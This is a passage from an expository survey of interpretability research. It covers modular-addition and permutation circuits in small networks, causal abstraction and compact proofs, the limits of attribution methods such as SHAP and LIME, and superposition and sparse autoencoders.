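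Zhong and colleagues then varied attention strength gradually between the two extremes. As it increased, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched only at higher strengths. One transformer with vectors of 1,024 entries learned the Pizza even with ordinary attention.

These results cover a minority of the networks, however. In the experiment, 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

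Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that the Clock and Pizza networks differ at all. They downloaded one network of each kind from the original project and examined the neurons' inputs before the step that replaces negative values with zero. They grouped the neurons by frequency and found that, in both networks, two values accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group's inputs. When they plotted these values for every pair of numbers being added, the points filled a disc, as the midpoints in the Pizza do. A network that added angles before this stage would have produced a circle. They found much the same in hundreds of networks they trained themselves, and they argue that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

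Neither of Zhong and colleagues' two measures separated every pair of networks, but the two kinds differed on average, by a large margin in gradient symmetry. Some neurons in the ordinary transformers also received a wave in a + b itself, which takes multiplication to compute. It seems most likely that both kinds of network start from midpoints and that ordinary attention adds some of the product that the Clock needs.

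The two groups also compared different parts of the networks. Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza by the pattern in the logits, because they found that the circuits producing it vary, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues rely mainly on the inputs to the neurons. Two networks can match in one of these and differ in the other.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, proposed a description general enough to cover both methods. The description is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones.

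Since 91 = 7 × 13, the Chinese remainder theorem lets us compute 50 + 51 modulo 91 by working modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately. Modulo 7, the numbers are 1 and 2, so the answer leaves a remainder of 3 and must be one of 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. Modulo 13, they are 11 and 12, which add up to 23, so the answer leaves a remainder of 10 and must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number from 0 to 90 on both lists is 10, which equals 101 − 91.

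Each list is a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers that leave the same remainder. Prime numbers such as 59 and 113 can't be split into smaller factors, as the theorem requires. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a run of numbers that are close to each other on one of the network's dials.

The example from the previous section, 50 + 80 = 17 modulo 113, shows how these work. On the dial with frequency 14, the numbers closest to 17 are 9 and 25, followed by 1 and 33. On the dial with frequency 35, the closest are 59 and 88, followed by 46 and 101. If one dial narrows the answer to {1, 9, 17, 25, 33} and the other to {17, 46, 59, 88, 101}, only 17 is in both sets. Real neurons respond to much wider runs of numbers, up to about half the dial, and more strongly near the middle, so the network adds up their scores instead of eliminating numbers.

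This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that if the frequencies are random, the number that suffices grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, seven random frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113 to give at least an even chance that every wrong answer scores less than three quarters of what the right answer scores. For a modulus a hundred times larger, 13 are enough. In the networks they trained, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve, over moduli that included primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors. With a modulus of 66, which has smaller factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

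The comparison with the theorem is loose in other respects. In the theorem, each factor supplies information that the others lack, so identifying a number modulo 91 takes its remainders modulo both 7 and 13. With a prime modulus, a single dial already separates all the answers, and the others only widen the margin. Any wave is positive on a run of neighboring numbers, so finding that neurons respond to approximate cosets is not much of a discovery. McCracken and colleagues say that the proof is simple because of how they chose the definition. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding are also an exception to the logarithmic rule. They learn every available frequency, and the researchers do not know why.

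### When two algorithms count as the same

Programmers often treat two different programs as the same algorithm. For example, breadth-first search explores connected points by visiting all the neighbors of a starting point, then the neighbors' neighbors, and so on. A program that does this is using breadth-first search whether it stores the points in a linked list or a queue. McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are likewise two ways of carrying out one more abstract algorithm.

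They connect this to the three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr proposed describing an information-processing system. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is its procedure, and the implementational level is its physical machinery. They place their approximate remainder theorem at the computational level. But if that level contains only the problem, every network that adds correctly has the same description there, including one that has memorized the whole table. "Combine several rough guesses about where the answer lies" already describes a procedure, although a less detailed one than "add the angles" or "find the midpoint".

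The right level of detail depends on what someone wants to predict. The abstract description is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will use with a larger modulus. Predicting which sums it will get wrong after losing all but one circle requires knowing whether it uses midpoints. So whether these networks use the same algorithm depends on the level of detail at which someone compares them.

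Researchers can contradict each other even when they describe the same network at the same level, as happened with networks that combine permutations.

### The dispute over permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement, such as a particular shuffle of five cards. Doing one shuffle after another gives a third shuffle, and every shuffle has one that undoes it. Mathematicians call a set of operations with these properties a group, and additions modulo 113 also form a group. Five cards have 120 possible shuffles. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to take any two of them and output the combined shuffle.

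They argued that the networks use matrices, or square tables of numbers. One can assign a matrix to every shuffle so that multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined one. Mathematicians call this assignment a representation, a different sense of the word from the usual one in neural network research. For addition on a dial, the matrices are rotations, so the Clock is a special case. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices of the two shuffles and multiplies them. For each candidate answer, it then multiplies the result by the matrix of the shuffle that undoes the candidate, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum is largest when the candidate is right.

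The evidence resembled that for modular addition. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two representations, one using single numbers and the other 4 × 4 matrices, explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. They could recover the matrices of the combined shuffles almost exactly from the activations. When they removed the part of the activations corresponding to the 4 × 4 matrices, the loss rose from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 of a uniform guess.

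In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues used the same setup and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They proposed that the neurons test for membership in cosets. A typical coset here is the set of all shuffles that move the card in position 1 to position 5.

One neuron can test for this with a sum. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card from position 1 to position 3. The combined shuffle will take it to position 5 only if the second shuffle moves the card in position 3 to position 5. To check this, the network can give the five possible middle positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron adds the value of the position where the first shuffle puts the card, and subtracts the value of the position from which the second shuffle fills position 5. If the positions match,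 the result is zero. Otherwise it is positive or negative, and a second neuron with the signs reversed detects the negative cases. There are 25 pairs of starting and final positions, and together the 25 tests identify the combined shuffle.

This account predicts some odd effects, which Stander and colleagues tested on 128 networks. Reversing the signs of both inputs to the neurons should do no harm, because zero stays zero, and accuracy was 100%. Reversing only one should ruin the test, and accuracy fell to zero. Replacing the neurons' usual function with the absolute value should help, because a single neuron could then detect both positive and negative mismatches, and the average loss fell from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm gives no reason to expect this. Stander and colleagues added that most of the earlier evidence fits the coset account equally well,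 because shuffles that share many cosets also score highly on the matrix measure.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier teams had noticed something real but missed how the neurons fit together. Their networks had learned a small set of points that the matrices of the shuffles move onto one another. For the 4 × 4 matrices there are five such points, evenly spaced in four dimensions. With shuffles of four cards, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. Each neuron deals with one pair of points. It therefore depends on a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and gives the same value to all the shuffles in a coset, as Stander and colleagues observed.

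The new account also explains why networks in Chughtai and colleagues' 50 training runs learned one representation with 4 × 4 matrices far more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the common one needs a set of only 5 points, and therefore at least 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 points and 100 neurons.

McCracken and colleagues suggest that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. They tested only modular addition. For permutations, they relied on the results of Stander and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues had already found to be incomplete.

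### Compact proofs as a stricter test

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the coset account could not apply, and the results went in the same direction. They concluded that an intervention can give strong evidence against an explanation if the explanation's prediction fails, but only weak evidence for it if the prediction holds.

They used a stricter test from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The researcher writes a program, called a verifier, that takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is false. Running the network on every input always gives a perfect guarantee, but it takes the longest. A good explanation should give a guarantee close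 to the true accuracy in less time. Yip and colleagues' proven limits on the error in modular addition came from the same line of research.

For the permutation networks, the verifier works as follows:

1. It builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates by how much the right answer beats the others in the idealized network. If the explanation is right, symmetry makes this margin the same for every pair of shuffles, so one run is enough.
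3. It calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealized ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must get all of them right.

Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards. Running every input took 2.20 seconds on average. The verifier based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. When they examined the failures, they found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation, for example because some pairs of points had no neuron, so the test had exposed gaps in their understanding. The verifier based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network.

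That 0% should not count heavily against the coset account, which describes the individual neurons correctly. Writing a verifier requires turning an informal explanation into a program and assuming the worst about everything the explanation leaves open, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. The method is also hard to apply to larger networks. Gross and colleagues developed it on a small transformer that has no neurons and finds the largest number in a list, and found that small errors with no pattern add up until the guarantee becomes too weak.

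### Causal abstraction

Stander and colleagues modeled their interventions on a more general approach called causal abstraction, developed by Atticus Geiger and others. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be mapped to the network's activations so that changing a variable in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network lead to the same output.

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching applied to both the algorithm and the network. The researcher copies a variable's value from one run of the algorithm into another, does the same in the network with the activations that supposedly encode that variable, and compares the two outputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the outputs agree.

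The difference network from the first section is a small example. It adds a neuron a for "only the first switch on" to a neuron b for "only the second switch on". Suppose someone proposes an algorithm that sets P to 1 if only the first switch is on, sets Q to 1 if only the second is on, and outputs 1 if P or Q is 1, where P corresponds to a and Q to b. There are four inputs to copy from and four to copy into, so P and a allow 16 interchange interventions. The algorithm and the network give the same output in 15 of them, an accuracy of about 94%. The exception is copying from "only the first switch on" into "only the second switch on", which makes both variables 1. The algorithm then outputs 1, but the network outputs 2. Changing "P or Q" to "P + Q" raises the accuracy to 100%. Ordinary inputs could not have revealed the mistake, because they never make both variables 1.

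### Several explanations that pass

More than one explanation can achieve high accuracy on this test, which makes a high score less reassuring. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using simple logical functions, like the one with two switches, and networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found that several different circuits could reproduce the same network's behavior, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm also passed the causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

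Neuron b in the counting network has two interpretations that fit all four ordinary inputs: "both switches are on" and "the number of switches on beyond the first". Setting each switch to 0.75 separates them, since b is then 0.5, but researchers would have to decide that such inputs matter.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) shows that if the map can be any nonlinear function, a network can pass the test for practically any algorithm, which makes the test nearly uninformative. Even language models with random weights, which could not do the task, reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. This is possible because the map itself can do the computation that the algorithm is supposed to explain. If every input leads to different activations, a complicated enough function can identify the input from them, calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs,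 and turn a change in that variable back into activations that give the required output.

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, which read variables as weighted sums of activations. Most studies do this, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it. However, linear maps can miss information that the activations contain. In the Pizza algorithm, the midpoint determines the answer for any pair that isn't opposite, but no weighted sum of its coordinates gives the position of a + b. A nonlinear map could find that position by doubling the midpoint's angle, but it would then be doing a step that the network's neurons have not yet carried out.

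Another response is to require an explanation to meet several complementary criteria, as in a framework that Méloux and colleagues point to. Compact proofs could supply a criterion that interchange interventions lack because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, they favor explanations that are simple as well as accurate. A map that amounts to a lookup table for every input would not shorten the proof, because checking it would take about as long as running the network on every input.

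## Explaining a single output after the fact

The common methods for explaining a single decision score each part of the input by its importance. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses a photograph of a dog and an acoustic guitar as an example. Google's Inception network, an image classifier, gave the photograph a 32% probability for electric guitar, 24% for acoustic guitar and 21% for Labrador. Scoring the parts of the photograph is meant to explain why the network ranked "electric guitar" first.

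### Four methods for one photograph

The simplest method is a gradient saliency map, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image classifiers. Let S(x) be the network's score for "electric guitar" on the photo x, and let xᵢ be the brightness of pixel i. The map gives each pixel the value

∂S/∂xᵢ.

This answers the question "Which pixels would change the score fastest if I altered them very slightly?"

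A gradient can miss inputs that matter. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give the example f(x) = 1 − r(1 − x), where r replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only reason that the output is 1. Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the photo:

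IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

With a baseline of 0, the input in the flat example gets a value of 1. The values always add up to S(x) − S(x′), so they divide the difference in score between this photo and a black image among the pixels.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, needs no gradients. It divides the photo into patches of similar pixels, grays out random sets of patches and records the network's score for each altered photo. It then fits a simple model g, here a weighted sum of at most ten patches, by minimizing

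Σ π(z) (S(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g).

The sum runs over the altered photos z, π(z) gives more weight to those closest to the original, and Ω(g) penalizes complicated models. LIME therefore finds the patches that best predict the network's score on photos similar to this one. For "electric guitar", those patches showed the fretboard, which Ribeiro and colleagues thought was a natural reason for the mistake.

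Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted a formula from game theory that divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Their method is called SHAP, and its scores are Shapley values. Let v(A) be the expected score given only the inputs in a set A, and let M be the number of inputs. Input i then gets

φᵢ = Σ_A [|A|! (M − |A| − 1)! / M!] · [v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A)],

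where A runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i. In other words, we reveal the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change in the expected score when input i appears. Ten patches have 1,024 subsets, but the pixels of a photo have far too many, so in practice programs estimate the values.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values each have a mathematical argument for being the only method that meets certain reasonable conditions, but the conditions differ, and the results can too. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline for both is 0. Integrated gradients credit the first input with the whole output of 1, while Shapley values credit each input with one half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, admit that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations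 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove four new versions.

### Shapley values for a modular adder

For the inputs 50 and 80, an ideal adder modulo 113 that weights the five frequencies from the earlier example equally gives the right answer, 17, a score of 5. To calculate Shapley values for this score, we can handle a missing input by averaging the score over all 113 values the input could have.

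| Known inputs | Expected score for 17 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Only 50 | 0 |
| Only 80 | 0 |
| 50 and 80 | 5 |

The first three scores are zero because each wave's positive and negative values cancel over a full set of numbers. Revealing 50 first doesn't change the expected score, and revealing it second raises the score by 5, so its average contribution is 2.5. The same is true of 80.

This result is correct, but anyone could have guessed it without seeing the network, since the two numbers play the same role in a sum. A network that used the Pizza method with the same five frequencies would give 17 a score of about 3.88, and each number would again get half, 1.94. We could instead explain the answer itself, counting 1 if the network answers 17 and 0 otherwise. Each number then gets 0.496 in every network that adds correctly, including one that has memorized all 12,769 answers.

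More generally, a method that sees only inputs and outputs cannot separate two networks that agree on every input it tries. With the two switches from the first section, LIME and SHAP would normally try only "on" and "off", and the counting network and the difference network agree on those inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues even require that two networks with the same output for every input get the same importance scores, which they call implementation invariance. They argue that training can arrive at either of two sets of weights by chance, and they see no point in an explanation that depends on which one it was. The requirement is sensible for finding out which inputs mattered, but a method that meets it cannot show which algorithm a network uses when a different algorithm would give the same outputs.

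Gradients with respect to the input also meet this requirement, but gradients taken inside a network don't always. The symmetry test that distinguished the Clock from the Pizza used gradients with respect to the vectors for a and b, which can change slightly in ways that no pair of whole numbers would produce.

Recording internal activity can also distinguish between systems with identical outputs. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares two small systems of this kind, one of which has feedback between its units. Noisy recordings of one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 for the right system after about 17 trials. With recordings of all four units, about four trials were enough.

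### Saliency maps of a randomized network

A saliency map should at least depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps do. They replaced the weights of an Inception network with random numbers in 17 stages, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained smaller networks on digit and clothing pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorized over 95% of the labels but could only guess on new pictures, so their maps ought to differ from those of normally trained networks.

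Plain gradient maps passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to highlight regions of the image. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained network.

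For a photo of a junco, a small bird, integrated gradients still showed the bird's outline after the researchers had randomized several blocks of the network. But the signs of the values were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With a black baseline, this difference is just the original photo, which shows through even when the gradients are noise.

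These tests can rule a method out, but a method that passes may still be wrong about which pixels matter. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the weight test only as a complementary check and cites published criticism of randomizing from the top down. The worry about edges also persists. *Feature salience* (2026) concludes that explanations are driven by what stands out in the input rather than by what is informative for the task.

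### When importance scores are no better than guessing

Someone who has been refused a loan may want to know whether a higher income would help. Suppose a model uses only income, measured so that the applicant's is 1, and consider two versions:

- Model A has the score x.
- Model B has the score 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x after that.

Suppose models A and B each score an applicant using only income. Both give a score of 0 at a baseline income of 0 and a score of 1 at the applicant's income. Any attribution method whose values add up to the difference between these scores must give income a value of 1 in both models, even though a small raise would increase the applicant's score in model A and lower it in model B.

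Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. Completeness means that the values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. Linearity means that if a model simply adds separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the value it would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both. For any importance value, and any way the output might respond to small changes in an input, a moderately flexible class of models contains one that combines the two. Whatever rule a user applies to the values to detect some behavior,

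specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The rule's sensitivity is the minimum probability that it detects the behavior in a model that has it. Its specificity is the minimum probability that it does not report the behavior in a model that lacks it. Guessing by coin flip does as well as the rule on these two measures.

The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, including strange ones that training might not produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks, ten on each of eight datasets (five tabular and three of images). For 20 examples per dataset, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the importance values predicted the change in output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. The image result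 matters less because each input was a single pixel, and few people need to know the effect of one pixel.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model on inputs changed to test it. They estimate that about 20,000 runs could show whether a model depends on ten pixels of a watermark, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, if the output cannot change too fast as the input changes.

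Correlated inputs cause a separate difficulty. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, retraining can produce equally accurate models, some of which rely more on the first input and others on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. This is a serious problem for claims about which inputs matter in general, but less so for explaining a particular network, because a ranking that changes after retraining may reflect a real difference between the networks.

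### Checking the scores against the network

One way to check an explanation is to remove the parts of the input it scores highest and see how much the output changes, but there are several versions of this test. Suppose a photo contains two guitars, either of which is enough for the network to label it "guitar", and an explanation highlights only the first. The label stays the same when the network is shown only that guitar, so the explanation scores well on "sufficiency". The label also stays the same when that guitar is deleted, so the explanation scores badly on "comprehensiveness". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these two criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and that either can conflict with a third common criterion. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness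 doesn't determine which criterion to use, so the choice must depend on the explanation's purpose.

The result also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that rankings of methods are highly sensitive to this choice, for example whether to add noise or fill the gap with plausible image content. As with ablation, the output may change just because the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data.

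*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares importance scores with the effects of interventions inside a network. The researchers used SHAP and integrated gradients to score 116 features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions. They then steered the model along each feature and measured the effect. The scores had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect and did not reliably predict its direction. The weights of a simple linear probe predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

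### The case for explaining one output

The developers of these methods did not necessarily set out to recover an algorithm. Sundararajan and colleagues write that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network". It would be unfair to reject their method for that if it helps with something else.

Explaining a single output after the fact takes little computation. Integrated gradients usually need 20 to 300 gradient calculations. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception network. LIME and the general version of SHAP also don't need access to the weights, so an outsider can apply them to a company's model.

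Ribeiro and colleagues found some evidence that LIME finds the right inputs. They applied it to simple text classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words mattered. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words.

"Why Should I Trust You?" also tested whether LIME's explanations help people find a classifier's mistake. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photos, chosen so that only the wolves had snow behind them. The classifier learned to detect snow. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, though the students had all studied machine learning and there was no comparison group that looked at the photos a second time without explanations.

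Importance scores can lead to discoveries about a network's internals. While studying a network that predicts how molecules behave, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms had identical scores despite having different neighbors. They then inspected the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

People can often contest a decision without knowing how the model combines its inputs. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. If the reason was an unpaid debt, the applicant can point out that the debt belongs to someone else. The stated reason still has to be accurate. For advice on what to change, it is safer to run the model on an altered application than to rely on an importance score.

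### What "post hoc" means

In the broadest sense, a post-hoc explanation is one produced after training, for a model that wasn't designed to be understandable. Reverse engineering is also post hoc in this sense, since it starts with a trained network, as Nanda and colleagues did. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term for a second model that imitates the first.

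A narrower sense of "post hoc" is more useful for comparing these methods with reverse engineering. It covers accounts of a single output that make no tested claim about the steps inside the network. The saliency map of the guitar photo is post hoc in this sense, and so is a language model's description of its own reasoning if nobody has checked it against the activations. The account of modular addition is not, because it covers every pair of numbers and the researchers tested it by changing parts of the network.

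The same techniques can be used to explain a single output or to reverse engineer a network's algorithm. Researchers can calculate gradients and Shapley values for internal features, and they can use activation patching to study a single prompt. The distinction depends on which claim they make and whether they test it.

### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin argues that for decisions such as bail or medical treatment, people should use models simple enough to understand directly instead of relying on explanations of black boxes.

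Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 factors. An algorithm that searches for short lists of rules produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years in three cases:

- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses.
- The person has more than three prior offenses.

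On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions.

COMPAS also shows how an explanation can mislead by matching a model's outputs while relying on different inputs. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a score that uses only those two could produce the same pattern.

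Saliency maps leave out what the network does with the pixels. In Rudin's example, the maps of one photo for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

Rudin goes further, saying that explanations "must be wrong". She argues that an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. But this only proves that an explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out. The five-cosine formula for modular addition misses 5% of the variation in the logits and still correctly describes how the network adds. Rudin's objection is stronger when nobody knows where an explanation fails. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a person facing a prison sentence can't tell whether their case is in the other 10%.

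Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. When she worked to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and being able to understand the results helped her team correct the data. Her claim is mainly about tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks because experts designed it by hand.

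Pixels and tokens have no such meanings. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, though she thinks designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries to extend the approach to text. It calls importance scores faithful if they predict the effect of intervening on the model, for example by hiding part of the text, and if training has prepared the model for such interventions. The second condition addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but both conditions could hold without anyone knowing how the model combines the words.

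## Whether single neurons stand for human concepts

Some neurons in image classifiers respond to one recognizable thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout. Others respond to a mix of things that no ordinary human concept covers. For example, neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. If most neurons were like this one, nobody could read a network's state from a list of its active neurons. Circuits would also be hard to follow, because each weight leading out of the neuron would pass on the signals for cats and cars together.

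Other evidence also suggested that many neurons don't stand for single human concepts. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported that a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer made sense to them. Neurons in language models seemed no easier to interpret, as Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). In 2023, researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median score was 0, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

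### Three features in two activations

The leading explanation was superposition. A network with more features than neurons could represent each feature as its own direction in the space of activations and let the directions overlap. The overlap causes little interference if the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

Suppose a network has only two activations for three features, "cat", "car" and "teapot". It can place them 120° apart:

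- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- teapot: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network adds the vectors of the features that are present. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each of the two activations by the matching entry of the feature's vector, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with zero.

| Present | Activations | Cat reading | Car reading | Teapot reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
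| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Teapot | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are wrong only when two or more features appear together. If each of the three features appears independently in 1% of inputs, this happens in only about 0.03% of inputs. A network that gave cats and cars a neuron each and ignored teapots would misread every input containing a teapot, which is 1% of inputs. But if each feature appeared in half the inputs, both schemes would fail on half the inputs, so overlapping would have no advantage.

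Both activations in the example are polysemantic. The first is 1 for a cat and −0.5 for a car or a teapot, although cars have nothing special in common with teapots. The example would work just as well with the three labels swapped. If real networks are like this, we can infer almost nothing about how a network groups things from which ones share a neuron.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, however. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways they can arise. In the simplest, the features are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with single neurons. For example, if two neurons represent one feature as (0.71, 0.71) and another as (0.71, −0.71), neither feature interferes with the other, but the first neuron responds equally to both.

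### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions that don't line up with neurons, researchers have to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns them from a large sample of the first network's activations. It turns each activation vector h into a longer list z, whose entries researchers call latents, and then tries to rebuild h from the list:

z = r(Wₑh + bₑ)

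ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Here r replaces negative numbers with zero, the matrices W and the constants b are trained weights, and each column of W_d is the direction that belongs to one latent. Training minimizes the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes every active latent, so that most latents are zero on any one input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The columns of W_d have a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging W_d.

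An autoencoder with three latents could recover the directions for cat, car and teapot. The sparsity penalty would distort the latents' values slightly. If λ is 0.1 and the input is a cat, the loss (1 − z)² + 0.1z is lowest at z = 0.95 instead of the true value of 1.

In 2023 the Anthropic researchers used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which were much easier to label than the neurons. In 2024 they applied it to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Related methods produce the features used in attribution graphs, which trace how those features influence each other as a model processes one prompt.

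### Where sparse autoencoders go wrong

An autoencoder's reconstruction of a language model's activations leaves out part of what the model uses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, found that replacing the activations at a single layer with their reconstruction usually made the model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits of latents requires replacing activations at several layers at once, which can be worse. The conversion into computing power relies on extrapolated curves, and Neel Nanda replied that the right curve is hard to find. But raw increases in loss can understate the damage, since an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is far more serious than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

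The penalty on active latents is also a poor guide to which latents are meaningful. In the example, a cat and a car together give the vector (0.5, 0.87), which has a length of 1. Reconstructing it from the "cat" and "car" latents incurs a penalty of 2λ, while a fourth latent pointing in that direction would incur only λ. If cats and cars appeared together often enough, training would favor a "cat and car" latent even if the original network never treated the pair as a unit.

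Absorption has the same cause. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes a latent that seemed to stand for "starts with S" but failed to fire on the word "short". A latent for "short" had taken over the information about the first letter, so only one latent had to activate instead of two. The label "starts with S" looks correct on most words but doesn't indicate the exceptions.

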